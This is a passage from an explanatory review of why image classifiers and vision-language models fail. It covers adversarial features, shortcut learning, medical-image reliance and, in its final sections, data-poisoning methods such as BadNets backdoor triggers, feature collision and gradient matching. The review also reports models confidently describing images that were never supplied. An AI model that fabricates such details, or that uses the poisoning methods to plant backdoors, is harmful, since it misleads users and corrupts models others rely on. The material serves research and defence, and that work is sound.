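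Two further tests support the distinction. When the team randomly flipped, cropped or rotated the altered images, 95.1% of the standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label, but 85.7% of the examples built not to transfer returned to the correct label. The team also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but attackers could still alter the features with changes no larger than before. This suggests that the two weaknesses have different causes.

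Crawford and colleagues dispute one part of the original argument. Ilyas and colleagues had built a "robust" training set by generating images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, which they took as evidence that fragility comes from the data, not the training method. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network had 42.2% robust accuracy at an attack budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it had only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks at that budget altered features rather than exploiting bugs, so the network had evidently learned fragile features even though its training set was meant to exclude them. Cleaning the data is therefore not enough, because the training method still influences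 which features a network extracts.

A rival account starts from how networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that a network can represent more features than it has units if the features are seldom active at the same time. This arrangement, called superposition, forces features to share units, so that activating one slightly activates others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the false signal in feature $j$ is

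$$\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

On ordinary images the sum stays small, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that all the terms add up. The linear account describes the same effect, but here it happens among features inside the network. This also suggests another reading of the mislabelled-image experiment, in which the altered images activate many real features that happen to interfere with the target class, and a new network can learn something from those features.

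Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small models that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. More superposition generally made the models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a full-sized image network, they could only show that robust versions are easier to break down into separate features, which is indirect evidence of less superposition. Nobody can yet vary superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness, so the only causal evidence comes from the small models.

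### Fragile features in medical images

Networks can use fragile patterns to get right answers, whichever side is right about the mechanism. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random targets on five collections of medical images, including CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound and tissue slides. Networks trained only on altered, relabelled images scored well above chance on all five. Their accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

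In the same study, adversarial training, which makes a network mostly avoid these features, lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points. But on images degraded with blur, noise or changed contrast, the adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones in four of the five collections. On degraded tissue slides they reached 45.78% accuracy, while ordinary networks fell to 24.89%. Fragile features can therefore cause errors even without an attack, for example when images from a new scanner differ from those in training. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the degradation was artificial, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown.

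### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Relying on useful but fragile features makes a network more accurate on unaltered photographs but less accurate under attack. In the cat-and-dog example, suppose that ear shape identifies the animal 84% of the time and that no change within the budget can disguise it. A network that relies on the faint pattern is almost always right on unaltered photographs and almost always wrong under attack, while one that relies only on ear shape is right 84% of the time in both cases. Ordinary training produces the first network because it measures success only on unaltered photographs.

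Ilyas and colleagues worked this out exactly for two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate rule is

$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{sign}\big(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives large weights to directions in which the data vary little, even if the two means differ only slightly there. A small step in such a direction changes the score a lot. Robust training behaves as if every direction were noisier than it is, which reduces those weights and lowers accuracy somewhat.

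Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict, though. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Training on this data with any standard loss still produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only robust training produces one that is both accurate and robust. Whether the conflict is inherent in photographs is an open question, and the answer may vary by task. People recognise ordinary objects accurately and are not fooled by the tiny changes that fool networks, which suggests that for everyday photographs much of the conflict comes from how networks learn.

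The experiment by Bai and colleagues gives almost no information about how much robustness a network loses as its accuracy rises, although they present it as further evidence that the two conflict. The pixels they inserted raised clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63% and made the network more fragile, but robust accuracy was only 0.07% to begin with and fell to zero. The experiment does show where an attack can concentrate.

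### Do theorems make adversarial examples inevitable?

Some mathematicians have argued that no classifier could be robust, however it was trained. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the points in any region that fills less than half the volume are close to that region's boundary. If a class occupies such a region, a small change to almost any image in it can move that image into another class.

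Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a bound in 2018. They assume that images lie in the cube $[0,1]^n$, that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class, and that the probability density of the class never exceeds some number $U$. An image from that class is then either misclassified already or within distance $\varepsilon$ of an adversarial example, with probability at least

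$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^{2}}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes. If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, then $U=1$ and a distance of 1 gives a probability above 99%. In a photograph with 150,528 values, that distance is a typical change of 0.0026 per value, less than one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

Photographs of one kind of object are far from evenly spread through the cube of possible images, because almost every point in it looks like noise. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how tightly real classes cluster. For each class in three image collections, they fitted the smallest box that was aligned with the main directions of variation and contained all the images. They wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$,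 so a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller box. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96.

A class confined to such a small box must have an enormous density, which makes the theorem useless. With $\lambda=0.80$, the bound rises above zero only when the attacker may change a typical value by about half of the brightness range, enough to ruin the picture. Attacks in the study needed typical changes of about 1% of the range or less. The rise in $\lambda$ with resolution may be partly an artefact, because the team expanded a few hundred original photographs per class to about 30,000 by flipping, cropping and similar edits. At 96 by 96 pixels, each image has 27,648 dimensions, almost as many as there are images in the expanded set. Even the smallest measured values of $\lambda$, however, are far too large for the theorem to apply.

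Other proofs have similar limits. Some assume that images come from a smooth transformation of Gaussian noise, and others assume that the data are well spread out and that the classifier already makes mistakes on unaltered images. By contrast, Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist if classes are tightly clustered and far enough apart. Real images seem to meet the first condition, but nobody has a practical way to check whether they meet the second. The theorems therefore don't establish whether robust recognition of photographs is possible.

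In practice, higher resolution makes attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on the same pictures at four sizes and measured the change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images. For one adversarially trained network on the seed photographs, the typical change per pixel value fell from 6.6 brightness steps at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.2 steps at 400 by 400. Ordinary networks showed the same trend. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

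Daniely and Mehalel proved a theorem about the networks themselves in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026). It covers convolutional networks, the standard design for images, which apply the same small filter at every position. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step of bounded length flips a two-class network's answer with probability at least 95%. The length of an image typically grows with the square root of its number of values, so the step is tiny relative to a large image.

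The proof shows that the network's output is at most some constant, that its gradient is at least some other constant, and that the gradient hardly changes within a short distance of the image. Following the gradient for that distance must then push the output past zero. Unlike the older theorems, this one assumes almost nothing about the images, so it can apply to real photographs. But it covers networks with random weights, as they are before training. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on how fast layers may widen, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, the most common one. The result suggests that convolutional networks start out fragile and that training would have to remove the fragility, but it does not prove that training fails to do so.

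### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues look for the geometric cause in the set of images that a network accepts as, say, a cat. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\big\{x\in[0,1]^{D}\ :\ p(c\mid x)>0.9\big\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of brightness values and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. To draw samples from the set, the researchers start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives the resulting image a probability above 90% of showing a cat.

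They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If $\lambda_j$ is now the variance in direction $j$, then

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.04. The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In high dimensions these distances are almost equal. Reliable estimates would take an enormous number of samples, so for networks this measure gives only a lower bound.

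| CIFAR-10 images, 3,072 values each | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

An ordinary network thus accepts images that vary in almost every possible direction, and nearly all of these images look like noise to a person. The mismatch also occurs with larger images. On ImageNet, the set of images an ordinary network accepted had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The figures for CLIP were similar, and were as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

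Salvatore and colleagues argue that such large sets cause adversarial examples, because a set that fills most of the space lies close to every image. Their evidence from real networks is a correlation. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay further from those sets, though none of the networks had been trained to lower the dimension. Adversarial training changes a network in many ways at once, and nobody has lowered the dimension on its own to see whether robustness follows, so the lower dimension could be a result of robustness.

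The two measurements also overlap. The samples start as random noise, which already has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise and the ratio stays high, whatever the true shape of the set. The 3,060 figure may therefore be largely another measure of how little an image has to change.

The causal argument comes from a toy model in which the accepted set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube. The average squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

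$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^{2}$$

where $R$ is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With $D=3072$, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for one that extends in every direction. A full change of 8/255 to every value has a squared length of only about 3, so even the closer ellipsoid would be out of an attacker's reach. The toy model shows that a higher dimension can bring a set closer, but it doesn't account for how close the sets of real networks are.

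In the most robust networks, people can recognise what a few of the accepted images show. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from noise, the classes with the lowest dimensions.

### Are people fooled too?

Images optimised to control the output of adversarially trained networks also affect human judgements, according to experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) and others reviewed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). Robust networks and people must therefore be sensitive to some of the same features. People may also have weaknesses of their own, as the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015. The comparison between networks and people has never been quite fair, because an attacker can compute a gradient for a network but not for a person.

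Networks that share some features can still disagree about what an image shows. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to test agreement among four highly robust ImageNet networks. For each pair, they searched for generated images that one network confidently assigned to one class, such as a lion, and the other to a different class, such as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images.

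The majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks, tested on images designed to make it disagree with another, matched people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average over the networks had to be 50%, because the two networks compared on each image always gave opposite answers and a person had to agree with exactly one of them. The test does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

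Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the images give a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. The images still came from a search for images on which robust networks disagree, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

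Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap to the narrow scope of adversarial training. The method requires a network to keep the same label within a small distance of each training photograph, but doesn't specify where one class should end and another begin in the much larger space beyond.

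## Do recognition systems also fail when nobody attacks them?

Recognition systems fail without an attacker when a cue that predicted the label in training no longer predicts it in use. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut if it isn't what people mean by the label. Ordinary training rewards the use of any cue that lowers the loss, so a network trained to recognize cows may learn to look for grass.

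*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere. It had learned to classify the objects by position and ignored their shape. The training data allowed this because shape, position and even the number of white pixels each gave the right label.

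Shortcuts are harder to detect than overfitting because the held-out examples contain the same shortcut as the training set. Only pictures from a different source reveal the problem.

Networks trained on photographs rely on cues such as background and texture. They may mislabel a cow on a beach, or describe an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A larger collection of photographs doesn't necessarily help, since cows mostly stand on grass in large collections too. Many networks also rely more on texture than on shape, and label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues call such cues shortcuts, and include the almost invisible patterns that adversarial examples exploit.

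### A pneumonia detector that relied on the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much a shortcut can inflate a medical model's test score. They trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on new patients from both and on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The three sources provided 158,323 X-rays in total.

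The model's AUC is the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.931 on new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Much of the higher score came from the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. About 92% of the test X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If one X-ray with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, the rule therefore ranks them correctly about 74% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties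 count as half.

To use this rule, a network must identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do this, and it identified the source of over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so hiding the token would not have concealed the source.

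The best evidence that the pneumonia model used such cues comes from an experiment that varied only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. All five training sets had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
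| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the model did better at the two hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction, but the pattern is consistent.

The original model scored 0.815 on Indiana's X-rays, which was no worse than its scores within either training hospital: 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The 0.931 was misleading because it came from mixing patients from those two hospitals, which had very different rates of disease.

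Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

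Some shortcuts would go undetected even if the model were tested at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that relies on the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

### Accuracy on photographs from elsewhere

Researchers test for such failures by collecting new images with the same labels. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Some conditions altered existing images with blur, noise, simulated fog or small adversarial changes. Others used unmodified photographs, including ImageNetV2, whose images were collected in the same way as the original test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. All 78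 models with standard training did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, although people do about equally well on both.

A model that does better on a new test may simply be better at recognising photographs in general. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

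Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to the models with standard training. It gives the expected accuracy on the shifted test for each level of accuracy on the standard test. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. If $\beta$ predicts shifted accuracies of 70% for the first and 80% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −4. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted photographs, but it loses more accuracy than expected.

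Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not help on natural photographs, even when they helped with artificial blur or noise. Only training on more varied data helped on several natural tests, and the gains were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and similar test sets, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.23.

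### Does web-scale training help?

CLIP, the public encoder trained on images and captions from the internet, showed much larger gains. CLIP models beat ImageNet-trained networks on sketches and artistic pictures of ImageNet objects but did worse on the ordinary ImageNet test. Researchers disagreed about whether this effective robustness came from learning with captions or from the training images.

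Most of the evidence suggests that the gain in robustness comes from the training images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that the size of the training set, the use of language and the loss function did not explain the gain, but that changing the source of the training images altered robustness substantially. In *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), replacing captions with a fixed phrase and a list of nouns and adjectives lowered accuracy but hardly affected effective robustness.

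CLIP's training method may still contribute a little to its robustness. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared CLIP models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures of image styles. The CLIP models were slightly more robust, possibly because captions carry more information than labels, but training on more varied images helped both kinds of model.

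If the images matter most, CLIP might do well merely because its training set contains pictures much like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a standard test of sketches, whereas the ImageNet training set had near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly labelled about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

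To measure the effect of this resemblance, the team found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test image. They then removed every LAION picture that resembled the test image more closely than this match did, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches explain only part of CLIP's advantage. The experiment doesn't show that CLIP can handle wholly unfamiliar styles, because the reduced collection could still contain many less similar sketches. In another experiment, the team kept only the 100 million images most similar to six common tests, and CLIP did about as well as with the full collection, so the relevance of the images evidently matters more than their number.

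### When expectation overrides the picture

Vision-language models can answer questions about far more subjects than an ImageNet classifier, but they may also take a shortcut by recognising a familiar subject and answering from what is usually true of it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing models altered pictures, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas-style logo with four stripes, and asking neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has.

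Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unmodified subjects correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy in counting, and 75.7% of their answers matched what the subject normally looks like. For birds with an extra leg, accuracy was 1.01%. Masking the background raised overall accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that familiar surroundings made the models more likely to give the expected answer.

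Newer models do much better on this test, though the gains are uneven. The scores in the table come from the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) and the *Seed2.0* web page, both from ByteDance, which makes the Seed models.

| Model | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% |
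| Seed2.0 Lite, April 2026 version | 80.6% |

A model might score better on one well-known test because it was trained on similar pictures. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) shows that the gains from such training can be narrow. Two small models went from 0% on the altered animals to between 22% and 35% after training on artificial drawings with different numbers of legs. They improved less, and less consistently, on other altered objects.

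Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, created 554 new pairs of pictures. Each pair shows the same subject with its normal number of parts and with an unusual number, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. The 16 models tested averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. About 77% of all errors on altered pictures gave the normal count, which random miscounting would not produce. Models missed a removed part more often than an added one.

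These results probably understate what the models can do, because the main test switched off step-by-step reasoning. But switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points, and the team did not report a comparable test for the two commercial models. Warning the models that some images were altered added 4.3 points.

The models can often answer correctly when the prompt contains worked examples. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 32 pictures with correct answers before asking about a new one. The tasks covered leg counts, colours, road sign shapes, and the directions and relative positions of objects. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on normal ones. Its biggest gain, 39.8 points, was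 on objects facing in unexpected directions, including straight up or down.

Wang and colleagues take the difference between 27.2 and 2.9 points as evidence that the examples did more than teach the answer format. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy on normal pictures was already high and had little room to rise. The 6.3-point fall in accuracy at counting the legs of normal animals is stronger evidence. The examples seem to have made the model rely less on its expectations, which are correct for normal animals. Since the examples didn't change the model's weights, the model must already have been able to use much of the visual evidence it hadn't been using.

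### Medical answers without the image

In medicine, a model can use the wording of a question as a shortcut instead of relying on the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions in two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. The team then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Without the images, GPT-5 still got 37.7% of them right, when guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, mostly because it declined to answer, which is the safer response.

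Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The team acknowledges that the new images may have been harder to interpret. An accuracy of 51.7% is still far above chance, so the model was evidently using the images, but less reliably than its original score suggested.

Models can also answer as though a missing image were present. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described details of these nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing scans, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. A failed upload could therefore produce a convincing but baseless diagnosis.

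Asadi and colleagues also found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual tests when the images were removed. The tests are therefore poor measures of vision, but the result doesn't show how much images contribute to the models' ability, since guessing earns some marks and many questions contain useful text. A small language model that cannot process images came top on a large chest X-ray test after training on the test's public questions, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

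Other medical tests depend more on the images. *JMed48k* (2026) tested 20 models on questions from Japanese licensing exams, with and without the pictures. GPT-5 mini scored 23.1 points higher with the pictures. Models built for medicine relied on them less, so specialised training does not guarantee that a model will make more use of a scan.

### Natural failures and deliberate attacks

*Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) argues that shortcut learning is a shared cause of natural failures and adversarial vulnerability, so a single remedy might address both. A shared cause is plausible, because in both cases a network relies on cues that people would not use. An attacker can also exploit an ordinary shortcut by adding the misleading cue to an input, or plant a new shortcut in the training data.

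Existing remedies, however, often help with one problem and not the other. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on groups of nearly identical video frames and measured each network's accuracy on the worst frame in each group. On one of the two video collections, these networks scored 6.7 points higher than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, for one common design, they still scored 8.5 points lower on those frames than networks trained without it. CLIP, by contrast, handles sketches well, but small, deliberately chosen changes easily fool it.

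Training on varied photographs can teach a network that cows also stand on beaches, but those photographs don't contain the precisely aligned pixel changes that an attacker computes. Adversarial training supplies those changes, but when they are limited to 8/255 of the pixel range, they are too small to turn a grassy background into sand.

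## How can an attacker plant errors through the training data?

The pneumonia detector learned by accident that a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis. An attacker who can add or change training examples can create such a shortcut on purpose. This is one form of data poisoning. Some poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything, while others cause errors only on inputs that the attacker chooses.

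### Wrong labels

The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes some of the images' labels but not the images themselves. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested this on two collections of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained three simple kinds of model, none of them a neural network, on 8,000 images from each collection, and gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the images a random wrong label. With 20% of the digits mislabelled, logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one.

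Random errors do little harm because they are spread over many different wrong labels. Suppose 20% of the images of a 3 are mislabeled, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine digits. Each wrong label then appears on only about 2% of the 3s, while 80% still have the right one, so a model that learns the most common label for each shape will still be right. An attacker can do more harm with fewer errors by making them consistent, for example by giving the same wrong label to every image with a certain mark.

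### Backdoors with a visible trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen mark, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in image networks by copying some of the training images, adding a small mark to each copy and changing its label. In one experiment the mark was a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Every backdoored network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the marked test digits, and the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

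The team then poisoned a system that finds US road signs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The networks misclassified 90.3% to 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

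In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% in the clean network. This drop is not visible in the averages. A tester who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but would still not have known about the trigger.

Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker ran the whole training process and could adjust its settings. In Khan and Abusaqer's comparison, changing the data was enough. They put a small white square in the corner of some images and labelled all of them class 0. The table shows the results for logistic regression on handwritten digits.

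| Poisoned share | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy with a backdoor | Marked images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 90.1% | – |
| 5% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 98.9% |
| 20% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |

Across all three models and both collections, the backdoor worked on at least 96.7% of marked images and lowered accuracy on unmarked images by at most 3.3 points. It worked almost perfectly even with the lowest share of poisoned images tested, so the comparison doesn't show how few would have been enough.

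### Why one model can learn both tasks

Let $p$ be the poisoned share of the training data, $T(x)$ an image with the trigger added and $t$ the attacker's label. Training on the poisoned collection then minimises

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+p\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(T(x)),t)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over images. The normal task and the attacker's task would conflict only if the same input needed two different answers. Ordinary images don't contain the trigger, so a model with enough capacity can do both tasks well.

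Suppose a label's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the trigger is one pixel that is 0 in every ordinary image and 1 in every poisoned one. Let $v$ be the weight that connects this pixel to the score for label $t$, the one the attacker wants. In an ordinary image the pixel adds $v\times 0=0$ to the score, so changing $v$ doesn't affect the loss for ordinary images, and training can raise $v$ until the poisoned images get label $t$. If label $t$ would otherwise be 5 points behind the correct label in a poisoned image, $v=10$ puts it 5 points ahead, which gives it a probability of about 99% if only these two labels are plausible. Training could likewise leave a network with any sensitivity to the constant pixels that Bai and colleagues inserted into photographs. That sensitivity arose by chance, whereas a poisoner chooses it.

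Real photographs have no pixel that is always dark, so a network has to learn to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in the digit networks responded specifically to it. In the road-sign networks, three groups of units in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present, while the other units behaved as usual. The network thus worked much like a large network that read the signs combined with a small one that could override it.

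An ordinary test set, however large, contains no triggers, so it measures the loss only on ordinary images.

### Poisons with correct labels

Anyone who looked through the *BadNets* training images could have found stop signs labelled as speed limits. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker avoids such obvious errors by changing each image only slightly and keeping its correct label. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences, tested three such attacks. Each is designed to make the trained model mislabel one particular image, which the attacker never alters.

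Suppose the attacker wants a certain photograph of a cat to be labelled "dog". In an attack called feature collision, the attacker takes photographs of dogs and changes each one, within a perturbation budget, until its features almost match those of the cat:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x_{\text{dog}}+\delta)-\phi(x_{\text{cat}})\big\|$$

Here $\phi$ is the part of the network that turns an image into features. People still see a dog in the altered image, so its label looks right. But its features resemble the cat's, so a model that learns to call them "dog" will tend to call the cat a dog too. Attackers used almost the same calculation to make commercial models describe a panda as a dog, but in this attack the altered image goes into the training set. A refinement called bullseye polytope surrounds the cat's features with those of several poisoned images, so the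 attack still works if the features shift a little.

Both methods suit a developer who reuses a pretrained encoder, because the attacker can then predict the features. When the developer trains a network from scratch, the attacker can use gradient matching instead. The attacker adjusts $m$ correctly labelled images until their average effect on the weights points in the same direction as the change that would make the model mislabel the cat:

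$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_j+\delta_j),\,y_j\big)\ \approx\ c\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{cat}}),\,\text{dog}\big),\qquad c>0$$

Each training step that fits the poisons then also moves the model closer to calling the cat a dog.

Han and colleagues tested each attack on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images. They ran 20 trials at each budget, with budgets ranging from 8 to 22 brightness steps. Without a defence, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials, gradient matching in 75% to 100% and feature collision in 15% to 35%. The attackers knew either the exact encoder or the network's design and how the developer would train it. On a larger collection with 200 classes, 250 poisons among 100,000 images succeeded only 30% of the time.

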